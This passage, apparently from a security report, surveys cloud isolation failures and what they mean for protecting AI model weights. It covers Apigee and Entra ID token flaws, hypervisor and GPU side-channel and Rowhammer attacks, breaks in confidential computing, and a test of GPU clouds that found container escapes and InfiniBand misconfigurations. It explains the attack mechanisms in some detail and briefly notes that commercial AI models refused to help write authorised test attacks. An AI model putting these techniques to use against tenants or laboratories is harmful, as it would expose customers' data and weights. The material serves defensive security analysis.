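Tenable found a similar mistake in Google's monitoring dashboards. Charts on a shared dashboard ran their database queries with the viewer's permissions, so a single visit could leak the viewer's data. In Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard*, the attacker writes queries that deliberately fail and include the victim's data in the error messages, which then appear in the attacker's logs. Google now asks viewers before it runs queries on data that doesn't belong to the dashboard's owner.

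### GatewayToHeaven: separate copies, shared storage

Programs have identities too, and a provider's own programs often have powerful ones. Apigee is a Google service that receives requests for a company's systems, checks them and passes them on. Google gives each customer's Apigee its own tenant project with separate machines, whereas the Cosmos DB gateway did not separate customers this way.

*GatewayToHeaven* describes how Amiad found that the copies were not fully separate. He first configured his own Apigee to pass requests to the metadata service of the machine it was running on. The metadata service rejects forwarded requests, which it recognises by a label that Apigee adds, but Apigee lets customers remove such labels. Amiad removed the label and received the token of a Google service identity.

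This identity had rights only in his own tenant project, but there it could read the disks and change the files in a bucket from which a second Google program loaded its code. That program collected request statistics and ran under a different identity. Amiad replaced some of the program's code, then flooded it with fake events until Google's systems started an extra machine, which loaded his version. The machine had no internet access, so his code saved the second identity's token in a storage bucket where he could collect it.

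The second identity could open storage that all Apigee customers shared. That storage appeared to hold details of every request to every customer, including the addresses of end users and, in some cases, their readable access tokens. An attacker with such a token could have acted as that user. If a developer had put Apigee in front of a private model, the attacker could perhaps have queried the model as a paying user. Nothing in the published account suggests a way to copy the model's weights.

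The identity also had permission to write. Amiad did not test this, for fear of damaging live systems, but *CVE-2025-13292* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms read and write access to other organisations' access logs and analytics. An attacker might therefore have altered the records a victim would use to investigate. Google owned the shared storage, so customers had no record of their own showing who had opened it. Google fixed the flaw and reported no abuse.

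### Entra ID: one pass for every organisation

The most far-reaching flaw was in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service. Dirk-Jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher who publishes as dirkjanm, found it in July 2025 while preparing conference talks. He writes in *One Token to rule them all* that it could have let him take over almost every Entra ID directory in the world.

Microsoft's services sometimes act for a user when they communicate with one another. Exchange, its email service, did this with an Actor token, an internal credential signed by Microsoft. Exchange put the token inside a second, unsigned message that named the user and the organisation's directory. Anyone who held a token could therefore put any user's name in the outer message. The token stayed valid for 24 hours and could not be revoked.

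Outsiders could get a pass too. Mollema got one by linking his own Exchange server to a test directory, and told The Stack that an attacker who knew the procedure could easily do the same with a trial account.

A pass should have worked only in the directory that had requested it, but Azure AD Graph, an older interface for reading and changing directories, did not check that the pass and the outer message named the same directory. Mollema changed the directory in the outer message. He expected a refusal but got an error that the user did not exist there, which meant that the interface had accepted the pass. When he used a valid user's number, it returned the other directory's data.

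Microsoft had assigned these numbers in sequence, and Mollema estimated that an attacker could guess one in minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a faster way. When a consultant joins a client's directory as a guest, the client's directory stores the consultant's number from their home directory. An attacker could use that number to enter the consultant's own organisation, look up its guests and repeat the process. Mollema tested the steps only in directories where he had permission, so the speed of such a chain is an estimate.

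An attacker posing as an ordinary user could have read an organisation's list of people, its security policies and the recovery keys for its encrypted laptops. Posing as a Global Admin, the highest role, would have let the attacker change all of this and take rights over the organisation's Azure subscriptions. The attacker could then have stolen any model weights a laboratory kept in Azure storage, while appearing to be one of its administrators.

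| Step in the attack | What the victim's logs would have shown |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the pass | Nothing |
| Writing the message that names a user | Nothing |
| Reading the victim's directory | Nothing |
| Creating an administrator or granting new rights | Usually an entry under a real administrator's name, with "Office 365 Exchange Online" or another Microsoft service as the display name |

The odd combination in the last row would have revealed the attacker to anyone who knew to look for it, but Mollema published a search for it only after the flaw was fixed.

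He reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. In August Microsoft also stopped customers from requesting such passes for the old interface. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* gives the flaw a severity of 10, the maximum. Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Customers could not check this in their own logs. Criminals and spies seek this kind of power, as the theft of a Microsoft signing key in 2023 showed.

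Microsoft's separate clouds for certain governments were probably safe from an attack that began in the public cloud because they sign tokens with their own keys, though Mollema could not test this. If he is right, the separate keys limited the damage even though those clouds may have had the same faulty check.

### What customers could have blocked

Customers had good defences against bucket squatting, some weaker ones against Tenable's attack, and none that would have stopped the Entra ID flaw.

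| Flaw | Settings that could have blocked it | Measures that could only have reduced the damage |
|---|---|---|
| VertexSquat and the model-upload flaw | Choosing a bucket the customer owns; a service perimeter | Limiting what the engineer's identity can open |
| GeminiSquat | A service perimeter | Keeping sensitive data out of the import |
| MountSquat | Choosing a bucket the customer owns; a service perimeter | Keeping secrets out of the shared folder |
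| Vertex AI Workbench | Possibly a perimeter that also restricts incoming requests | Limiting what each employee can open |
| GatewayToHeaven | None in the cloud version | Keeping secrets out of web addresses; sending logs elsewhere; turning off analytics |
| Entra ID | None | Watching for unexpected administrator changes |

The simplest defence against squatting is to create a bucket and tell the software to use it. A customer can also create the predictable buckets before an attacker does, or add an ownership check to its own scripts. Google also lets customers name buckets after an internet domain they have proved they own. None of this helps if a Google product generates the bucket name and doesn't let the customer choose it.

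A service perimeter covers that case. Google's version, VPC Service Controls, blocks transfers between resources inside a boundary and those outside it. Amiad argues in *Mitigating Bucket Squatting in Google Cloud* that the perimeter also covers managed products attached to a customer's project, so an upload to a squatter's bucket fails even when Google's software chose the bucket. The customer has to list every outside bucket it needs, which takes some effort in a laboratory that shares data with partners.

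The perimeter protects only requests that start inside it. An engineer who runs Google's Python library on a laptop outside the perimeter could presumably still upload a model to the wrong bucket. The perimeter in Amiad's guide also accepts all incoming requests, because squatting relies only on an outgoing request, so it would not have stopped a thief with an employee's token from Workbench. A perimeter that accepted requests only from the company's network might have stopped the thief.

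Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a 2024 flaw in perimeters. Someone inside a perimeter could hide data in the web address of a file and ask a Gemini model to fetch the file. Google's service then sent the data outside the perimeter.

In *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities*, Amiad responds to GatewayToHeaven by recommending that customers send a second copy of the logs to storage they control. This would have preserved an accurate record, though it would not have kept an attacker out. Customers could have avoided the flaw by running Apigee Hybrid on their own machines, since it did not use the shared storage. They would then have had to secure those machines themselves, and Amiad advises smaller organisations to stay with the version Google hosts.

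A customer's choice of architecture can also protect it by luck. On 23 September 2025, Google Cloud discovered that Vertex AI was sending some models' responses to the wrong recipients. Internal relay software mishandled a rare kind of request and then delivered one request's response to the next. No attacker was involved. The fault affected third-party models, including Claude, and some models that customers had deployed themselves behind a public endpoint. Customers with a dedicated or private endpoint were not affected.

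Actor tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the Entra ID feature that lets an organisation refuse logins from unknown devices or places. A careful laboratory would have used it to protect its administrators, but even the strictest policy gave no protection against this flaw.

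## Virtual machines and shared chips: design evidence and laboratory attacks

Few of the break-ins described so far defeated a hypervisor. PwnEscape, which read host memory from inside a virtual machine, is the clearest exception. The large cloud providers have put a lot of work into the hypervisor and the hardware around it, and independent researchers have tested both.

### AWS Nitro

In a traditional design, the hypervisor shares the server's main processor with a full host operating system that handles disks and networking for every tenant. That operating system is large, and a flaw in it can expose every tenant on the server. AWS launched its Nitro System in 2017 to move most of the disk and network handling onto separate hardware.

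AWS describes three main parts of its Nitro System. Nitro Cards are devices that control the server and handle its storage and network traffic, independently of the main board that holds its processors and memory. The Nitro Security Chip checks the system's software at start-up and protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes, which also makes it possible to rent out bare metal. This leaves the Nitro Hypervisor little to do except divide memory and processors among virtual machines, so AWS could keep it very small. Microsoft and Google have built offload cards too. Such a card protects tenants only if they can't reprogram it, and some GPU clouds have left network cards open to reprogramming by tenants.

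AWS also designed Nitro to keep out its own staff. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that even the most privileged operators can use only administrative interfaces that record their actions and give no access to customers' workloads. The security company NCC Group has reviewed this design, and AWS (2026) says the restriction is in its service terms, which makes it legally binding. If the design works as described, an intruder can't use a technician's stolen login to read a running model's memory.

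AWS has promoted Nitro to AI developers on these grounds since at least April 2024, when it called the security of model weights "paramount", according to AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* (2024). Nitro protects the servers that customers rent, but not the storage buckets and managed services that weights also pass through.

### A mathematical proof for one component

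In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and takes over the job of keeping virtual machines apart. AWS now includes it in every virtual machine type that uses Graviton5, the company's own processor.

The engine's most important job is to control the tables that the processor uses to translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into real locations in the server's memory. These tables are separate from the virtual machine's own, and the virtual machine can't change them. Whoever controls them decides which memory each tenant can reach. The rest of the hypervisor now has to request changes through the engine, so a bug elsewhere in the hypervisor should no longer be enough to expose a tenant's memory.

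AWS used formal verification to check the engine. Testing tries a program on selected inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input and state in a mathematical model of the program. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what the team proved:

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each operation does exactly what its written specification requires, always finishes, and never crashes or reads outside its own memory |
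| Confidentiality | If two servers differ only in one virtual machine's private data, an outside observer can't tell them apart, except through information that machine may release |
| Integrity | An operation on one virtual machine never changes the private state of another |

The proofs run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step. No other provider-side component in these cases has evidence this strong. Within their model, the proofs rule out any sequence of requests that would open a security hole, including unusual ones that testing could miss.

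How much the model includes therefore matters a great deal. Mulligan wrote in 2025 that the proof of correctness covered all the engine's operations, but Saidi says it covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Saidi's narrower description is safer to rely on. AWS plans to extend the proofs to the engine's other major security components. The proof does not yet benefit developers whose weights are on servers with other processors.

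The proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly translates the program's source code into machine instructions. Outsiders can't yet check all of this themselves, but AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

Even a perfect proof of the engine would not have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face, which ran on AWS, because the researchers never had to attack the hypervisor. The assumption about hardware is open to doubt, because researchers have repeatedly found that processors do not keep tenants' data as separate as their manuals suggest.

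### How a processor leaks secrets

A side channel reveals a secret through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that compares a guess with a secret and stops at the first wrong character. A guess that begins correctly takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker can work out the secret one character at a time by timing many guesses.

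Processors have a similar weakness in their caches, which are small stores of recently used data. A program can read data faster from a cache than from main memory, so it can time its own reads to learn what the cache holds.

Caches become more dangerous because processors work ahead. When a program checks whether a request is valid, the processor predicts the result and starts the next steps before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results of those steps, but the data it fetched stays in the cache. In a Spectre attack, named after a flaw that researchers published in January 2018, the attacker gets the processor to fetch a secret during those steps, and then a second item whose location depends on the secret. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which item was fetched, which reveals the secret.

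Two tenants in separate virtual machines may share a processor, and therefore its caches. Information can pass between them even when the software on both sides works correctly.

### L1TF Reloaded: reading a neighbour's memory on Google's cloud

L1TF, another flaw from 2018, affects older Intel processors. A virtual machine has its own tables for translating memory addresses, in addition to the ones the provider controls. If an entry in the tenant's table is marked invalid, an affected processor stops translating before it reaches the provider's table. It still checks the level-one cache, the fastest one, for the address in the tenant's entry and briefly uses any data it finds. A tenant can write any address into that entry, so it can read any of the server's data that is in that cache.

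A proof that assumes correct hardware can't rule out this kind of failure, in which the processor doesn't check the provider's tables, even if those tables are correct.

A complete software fix would have made virtual machines much slower, so providers chose measures that slowed them less. They emptied the cache before a tenant's virtual machine ran and stopped different tenants from using the same processor core at the same time. In August 2018, AWS told customers in *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that all its hosts had new protections.

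These measures left one gap. A core can run two threads that share a level-one cache, and the hypervisor may be handling a tenant's request on one thread while that tenant runs on the other. Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit this in practice, since the hypervisor normally fetches nothing sensitive then.

*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes a way to make the processor fetch secrets. The researchers looked for code with a "half-Spectre" pattern, in which the processor may fetch data from a forbidden place but no second step reveals it. Programmers often leave such code alone because it is harmless by itself. In 2020, Google removed the instances it had found in KVM, the Linux hypervisor that both Google and AWS build on, but the researchers found another.

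The attack needed both of the old flaws and used two threads of one virtual machine. The first thread sent the hypervisor a request containing an invalid number. Before the hypervisor's check rejected the number, the processor worked ahead and fetched data from an address the attacker chose. The second thread then used L1TF to read that data from the shared cache.

### What the attack achieved on two clouds

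The researchers, from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham, rented servers through ordinary accounts on both clouds, with the companies' permission but without inside information. To protect other customers, they used dedicated machines that ran only their own virtual machines. AWS and Google confirmed that these machines had the same hardware and software as shared ones.

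The attack leaked about one byte per second. On Google's cloud, roughly half the bytes were wrong because of an extra defence that Google has not described publicly. The researchers worked around the errors by repeatedly checking whether the data made sense. For example, they could check the web server's private key they were looking for because it consists of two large prime numbers, and a wrongly copied number would almost certainly not be prime.

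The attack spent most of its time searching hundreds of gigabytes of memory for the key. It first located the hypervisor's records, followed them to the victim's virtual machine, then found the web server and its key. It succeeded in 25 of 28 runs on Google's cloud, taking 14.2 hours on average. Reading the key took less than half an hour. When the researchers added virtual machines that kept the cache, disks and network busy, all ten runs succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours.

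On AWS, the same attack could read the hypervisor's data and detect other virtual machines, but it could not read their contents. AWS had removed tenants' memory from the hypervisor's map of the server, so the hypervisor had no address through which the processor could fetch it. This is good evidence for Nitro, because outsiders attacked it without knowing about the defence, but it does not prove that nothing can leak. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) could still read some of the hypervisor's records about a neighbouring virtual machine, and they did not determine whether tenant data remained elsewhere, such as in the buffers that carry disk and network traffic.

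The researchers told both companies in May 2025 and published the attack in August. Both companies installed a Linux fix for the faulty code. On its affected machines, Google also added Address Space Isolation, which keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's reach except when the hypervisor needs it. Google agreed that the attack had directly threatened customers and paid $151,515, the top reward in its cloud programme according to SecurityWeek. In *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, Saidi told customers that data on Nitro was not at risk and that they did not need to act.

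Newer Intel processors don't have the L1TF flaw, but cloud providers keep servers for many years. The researchers estimated from public lists that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel-based general-purpose machine types and 4 of Google's 20 might use affected processors. They also warned that other providers could be at risk.

The experiment shows that a customer could have stolen another customer's key. There is no report of anyone having done so, but that is only modestly reassuring, because neither company's monitoring detected the researchers' attacks over several months, although Google had been watching for some attacks of this type since 2018. An attacker also needs a victim on the same physical server. The researchers put one there, whereas a real attacker would have to rent virtual machines and find out which other customers were on the same servers. A laboratory that rents whole servers for its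 models doesn't share them with other customers, but its smaller machines, such as one that holds the credentials for a storage bucket, may run on shared servers.

### VMScape and other leaks

VMScape, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich, targets the branch predictor, the part of the processor that predicts which instructions come next. The predictor relies on past behaviour, so a virtual machine can train it to make wrong predictions when the host's software later runs on the same core.

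The researchers used this to leak the memory of QEMU, a program that often works alongside KVM to simulate a virtual machine's devices. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that they read 32 bytes per second on a host with AMD's Zen 4 processor. They found and copied a disk encryption key in 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, without changing the host's software or default settings.

QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, so this demonstration exposed the provider's secrets for one machine and did not directly read a neighbour's memory. Those secrets could still help an attacker carry out further attacks. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the main Linux distributions released patches. *VMSCAPE*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, lists affected processors from AMD's whole Zen series and several Intel generations. The default fix clears the branch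 predictor after a possibly hostile virtual machine has run and before QEMU takes over. According to Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025), the company's existing countermeasures were sufficient once Linux applied them to software such as QEMU.

Tenants are easier to attack when they share more than a processor. Cloudflare Workers runs many customers' small programs inside a single process, without separate virtual machines. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a Spectre attack on Workers that stole another program's login token at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times as fast as an earlier attack. Cloudflare stops a program after 30 seconds of processor time, but the researchers kept theirs running for more than 20 hours by using another feature of the service. Cloudflare found no sign of real attacks, and The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located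 Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that the company says it has mitigated the problem.

| Attack | What it read | Where researchers tested it | Leak rate | Time to get a secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded (2025) | Another virtual machine's memory | Google N1 servers; on AWS C5 servers it read only hypervisor data | About 1 byte per second | 14.2 hours on average for a web server's key |
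| VMScape (2025) | The memory of QEMU on the host | KVM and QEMU on AMD Zen 4 | 32 bytes per second | 18 minutes for a disk key |
| Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers (2026) | Another program's memory in the same process | Cloudflare Workers | Up to 1.5 bytes per second | Within one run of the attacking program |

At these rates an attacker can steal a key but not terabytes of weights.

Researchers are still finding leaks in newer processors. In November 2026, Google warned customers about three side channels in AMD's Turin processors that could expose one process's data to another inside a virtual machine. Customers had to update their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Because the leaks are between processes in one tenant's virtual machine, they matter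 most to platforms that run several customers' containers inside one virtual machine.

### Rowhammer: changing data in a GPU's memory

Unlike side channels, which let an attacker read data, Rowhammer lets an attacker change it. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in tightly packed rows. Rapidly rereading the same rows can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and flip a bit there, even if the attacker has no permission to write to that row.

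*GPUHammer* (2025) showed that this works on a GPU. Researchers hammered the memory of three NVIDIA GPUs for 30 hours per bank (a section of a memory chip). They got eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 in a workstation, and none on an RTX 3080 in a laptop or an A100 in the cloud. The two RTX cards use GDDR6, a cheaper type of memory common in graphics cards. The A100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as accelerators for the largest AI models generally do.

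Even eight flips in 30 hours per bank can be dangerous, because a single flip in the right place can be enough for an attack. *GPUBreach* (2026) targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can access, like the tables that separate virtual machines. By corrupting them, an ordinary program could take control of the GPU and then of the computer's main processor.

For that attack, the researchers assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair some errors. They found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory, so a provider or customer may prefer to leave it off.

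Turning on ECC is no longer a complete defense. *GPUThor* (September 2026) describes more effective hammering patterns that work on GPUs with GDDR6 even when ECC is on.

An attacker must share a GPU with another tenant to tamper with that tenant's data directly. *GPUThor* considers time-sharing clouds, where users take turns on one GPU. Time-sharing suits small jobs that would leave most of a GPU idle. A frontier model fills many whole GPUs, so such an attack normally wouldn't be able to target it.

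*GPUThor* also considers an attacker who has sole use of the GPU and uses bit flips to become root on the computer. As with the flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit, this attack threatens other tenants only where a platform runs several customers' containers on one operating system. The attacker could then reach the other customers' containers without sharing a GPU with them.

The GPUs most likely to hold frontier weights remain the least tested. In May 2026, *GPUBreach* reported no known demonstration of an attack on HBM in server GPUs. But NVIDIA's notice suggests that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, and an unsuccessful attack on one A100 is weak evidence that a better hammering pattern would also fail.

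### What confidential computing promises

With Nitro, tenants trust AWS to build a system that its own staff can't get into. Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant even if the provider's hypervisor or staff are hostile. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes this promise as keeping data private and computations correct even when an attacker has full control of the surrounding system.

Processors with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read. NVIDIA offers similar protection on some GPUs. Intel SGX protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

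A hostile provider could get around encryption alone by starting a different program or running the tenant's software on an unprotected machine. The chip therefore uses a secret key to sign an attestation report identifying the software it has loaded. A developer can keep the weights encrypted in storage and release the decryption key only after receiving a valid report. The provider, or an intruder who controls its hypervisor, would then see only encrypted data.

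This moves much of the trust from the cloud provider to the chip's manufacturer. It also makes attestation keys valuable to attackers, because anyone who steals one can sign a false report and trick a developer into sending the weights to an unprotected machine.

### Attacks with a device inside the server

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that stole such keys. Its main tool is an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the data passing between them. The parts cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

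The recorded data is encrypted, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An attacker who sees a pattern repeated at an address therefore knows that the underlying value has returned. The TEE.fail researchers worked out a secret key by watching these repetitions while the processor used it. They did this on fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including AMD processors with a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from a device on the wires.

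The researchers also used the stolen attestation keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads unprotected while the attestation check still passed. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. A full fix would require different encryption hardware in the processor.

Two other attacks use an interposer to interfere with memory instead of just recording it. Battering RAM, also from 2025, makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. DDRop, from September 2026, feeds the processor old encrypted data instead of the current version. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, but the attacker needs both the interposer and control of the server's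 software.

All of these attacks require someone to open the server, so another tenant can't carry them out, and neither can a criminal who has broken in over the internet. The attacker could be a dishonest technician, a maintenance contractor, or an agent of a government that can order the provider to let them in. *TEE Anchor* points out that a tightly guarded data centre gives better protection against such attacks. A developer who uses a small provider in a building run by someone else has to trust the building's staff as well as the provider's.

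Guarding the building still leaves the risk from stolen attestation keys. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and use it to make an unprotected machine elsewhere look genuine. A developer who checks only that the attestation report comes from a real Intel or AMD chip would not notice. To use this against a laboratory on a large cloud, the attacker would also have to divert its work to the false machine, perhaps by breaking into the control plane. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation also vouch for the machine, so that a valid chip key alone would not be enough.

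### Attacks from a compromised hypervisor

Attacks that need only software are more worrying for a developer who fears remote intruders. Confidential computing is supposed to protect tenants even if an intruder takes over the provider's hypervisor, but several attacks launched from the hypervisor have broken it on AMD processors.

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, exploits the way AMD processors search their cache. To save time, the processor guesses where data is from a short code, called a micro-tag, that it computes from the address. Different addresses can have the same micro-tag. An attacker who controls the host chooses an address whose micro-tag matches that of protected data, and the processor briefly uses the wrong data. The researchers used this to extract data from virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. A second attack from the same month, Mior, can also change a protected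 virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

Attestation can also fail without an interposer. Developers often use attestation reports to check that a machine has the latest security fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the root secret behind those reports on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. With that secret, a hostile host could make an outdated machine appear fully updated, so a developer deciding whether to release the weights to a compromised Milan server could not trust its report.

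Researchers have also targeted model weights. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted weights by observing how encrypted memory changed. It used the same general weakness as TEE.fail.

All these attacks require control of the host or physical access to it. An intruder with either can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory without exploiting a processor flaw. With confidential computing, the intruder needs a working attack on the particular chip, and the developer has to keep track of which chips have one.

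## A field test of 25 GPU clouds

Outside researchers have less reason to test GPU clouds, or neoclouds, than the largest general clouds. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws, but Together is the only neocloud known to pay for such reports, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 30 August 2026). The article describes a rare public test of many neoclouds at once.

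The three work with SemiAnalysis, a research company that publishes the ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, its team tested 32 clusters at 25 providers and looked more briefly at many others. The providers supplied the clusters, and the testers had an ordinary customer's access. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years, and for settings that contradicted published advice. In most cases they only had to compare a software version with the oldest safe one or check a configuration.

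The team wrote most of its test attacks by hand or with open AI models, because the strongest commercial models often refused to help. An attacker could therefore have done the same without new discoveries or the best AI.

### An old escape that still worked

In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed NVIDIAScape, the flaw that lets a container image run code as root on its host. About a year later, the flaw was still exploitable at several of the providers. The testers checked for it with an image that would leave a harmless record if a privileged program on the host loaded code from it. The record appeared, so the image's code had run outside the container.

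The escape gave Nanos and colleagues root on the virtual machine running the container. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the test does not show how strong that barrier was. They call this a good example of layered security, which is fair if each virtual machine held only one customer's containers, but they do not say whether it did.

Many of the tested providers were slow to update. Only a handful had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others updated once a month or less often. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks, running outdated versions of Docker, runc, NVIDIA's CUDA software and the network card's firmware. Even Azure, which had a much higher rating, ran an outdated NVIDIA driver in one environment. An old version number is weaker evidence of an isolation flaw than a working escape, since the vulnerable feature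 may be switched off.

### A shared cluster, broken in an afternoon

One provider put its customers on a single Kubernetes cluster and separated them with vCluster, open-source software that creates virtual clusters inside a real one. Each customer appeared to have their own cluster, but the customers shared nodes and cluster-wide services.

Logged in to their own account, the testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on the nodes and the resources of the physical hosts. This prompted them to look further, and they soon found more serious problems. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules did not properly block connections between tenants. The kubelet on every node, which can run commands inside pods, had a public internet address.

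Together these faults opened three possible routes to other tenants' credentials and to running code in their workloads. The team built an attack for one route in an afternoon. The provider then set up a second tenant for the team, and the attack ran code there. This proved, without involving a real customer, that the boundary between tenants had failed.

One of the real customers on the cluster sold access to open models, partly through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many model providers. An attacker could have read those users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. A coding agent that runs commands without asking for approval might then have executed commands the attacker put in an answer. The attack could therefore have affected people who had probably never heard of the GPU cloud. An attacker would have gained nothing by copying an open model's weights, but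 could have stolen a private model that a company served on the same cluster.

The testers had to follow up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

vCluster, the company behind the software, replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which distinguishes control-plane isolation from hard isolation. A separate control plane lets each customer choose a Kubernetes version and create namespaces without affecting others, but it does not stop a container escape on a node that two customers share. Hard isolation requires a separate network for each tenant and nodes that belong to only one tenant's cluster, which vCluster calls Private Nodes. The company says its documentation already told providers to do this.

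The distinction is sound, and AWS makes a similar one, treating only a whole cluster as a strong boundary. But the provider may not be entirely to blame. Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, and the software on this cluster was more than two years old in mid-2026. If its vCluster version was that old too, the provider could not have chosen Private Nodes when it built the cluster, though it could have upgraded later.

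vCluster also has a commercial interest in the matter. It sells software for building such clusters, learned of the findings before publication and advised the provider on its new design. SemiAnalysis's rating criteria mention vCluster by name as an acceptable kind of isolation, a fact that vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* uses in its marketing. The two companies' agreement is therefore not independent confirmation, although vCluster's work with the provider does support the basic facts of the case.

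### One key behind every dashboard

Another provider gave each customer a web page for monitoring their machines. The page used Grafana, which draws charts, and Prometheus, a database of measurements. It showed the testers their own four machines and one belonging to another customer. The provider fixed the page after the testers reported the problem.

The testers then examined the key that the page used to fetch its data and found that it could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The provider had separated its customers only in the display, so anyone who took the key from the page could bypass that separation by querying the database directly.

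This key worked across the whole platform, like the master key in CosmosEscape, though the testers describe it only as a way to read data. It exposed how busy each tenant's GPUs were, how much storage each folder used, project and pod names, and how many requests each tenant's models received. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place. The provider fixed the fault within a week, and the testers checked the repair.

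An attacker could use the information on this list to choose a target, even though it includes no passwords or model weights. Folder names might show where a lab keeps its checkpoints, and a sudden drop in GPU use might show that a training run has finished.

### What an InfiniBand key does

Frontier developers usually rent bare metal, so they would not have been on the shared nodes in the vCluster case. They may still share the provider's networks with other tenants.

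Many GPU clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a fast network designed for supercomputers. It lets one server move data directly into another's memory, including GPU memory. Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, explains that InfiniBand's designers had in mind settings with many users but no hostile ones. A GPU cloud has to assume that some tenants are hostile and have root on the servers they rent.

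The provider separates tenants by dividing the network into partitions, groups of machines that may communicate. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. Limited members can communicate only with full members, who can communicate with everyone in the partition. A central program called the subnet manager assigns the keys. The server's network adapter and the switch it connects to reject packets with any other key. The check in the switch is an important backup because tenants can attack an adapter in a server they control.

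Every InfiniBand network also has a default partition that includes all the adapters, so that the subnet manager can reach them. Tenants should be limited members of it, which lets them communicate with the manager but not with each other. NVIDIA, which makes the equipment, gives providers this instruction. If tenants are full members, they can all communicate through the default partition, whatever other partitions the provider has created.

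Nanos and colleagues found two clusters with this mistake, along with faults in other keys:

| Key | What it protects | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition key | Which machines may communicate | The tenant had a new partition, but full membership of the default one was still active | The tenant was a full member of both its own partition and the default one |
| Subnet administration key | Sensitive requests to the network's central directory | Wrongly configured | No fault reported |
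| Management key | Changes to the settings of adapters and switches | No fault reported | Missing |

In the first cluster, a standard diagnostic program listed 532 names of machines and other endpoints, including those of other customers. The testers stopped there. In the second cluster, they could find 80 nodes on the network, but their own four nodes could not reach one another over it. The provider said it had not finished preparing the cluster and had left out the management key in its rush to deliver the machines.

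Seeing a machine's name does not let someone read its memory, which InfiniBand protects with further keys. The testers did not try to get past those keys. The missing management key may have been more dangerous. Oracle warns that any server on the default partition could in theory send commands that reprogram parts of the network. Adapters and switches with a management key ignore such commands unless they contain the key.

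The second provider also used a single login key that gave root access to every host in the cluster, so anyone who stole it could have controlled them all without attacking the network.

One of the InfiniBand findings dates from November 2025, before the main test. The provider said its engineers had corrected the keys by the end of that year. In April 2026 its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the sentence about visible endpoints, because it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

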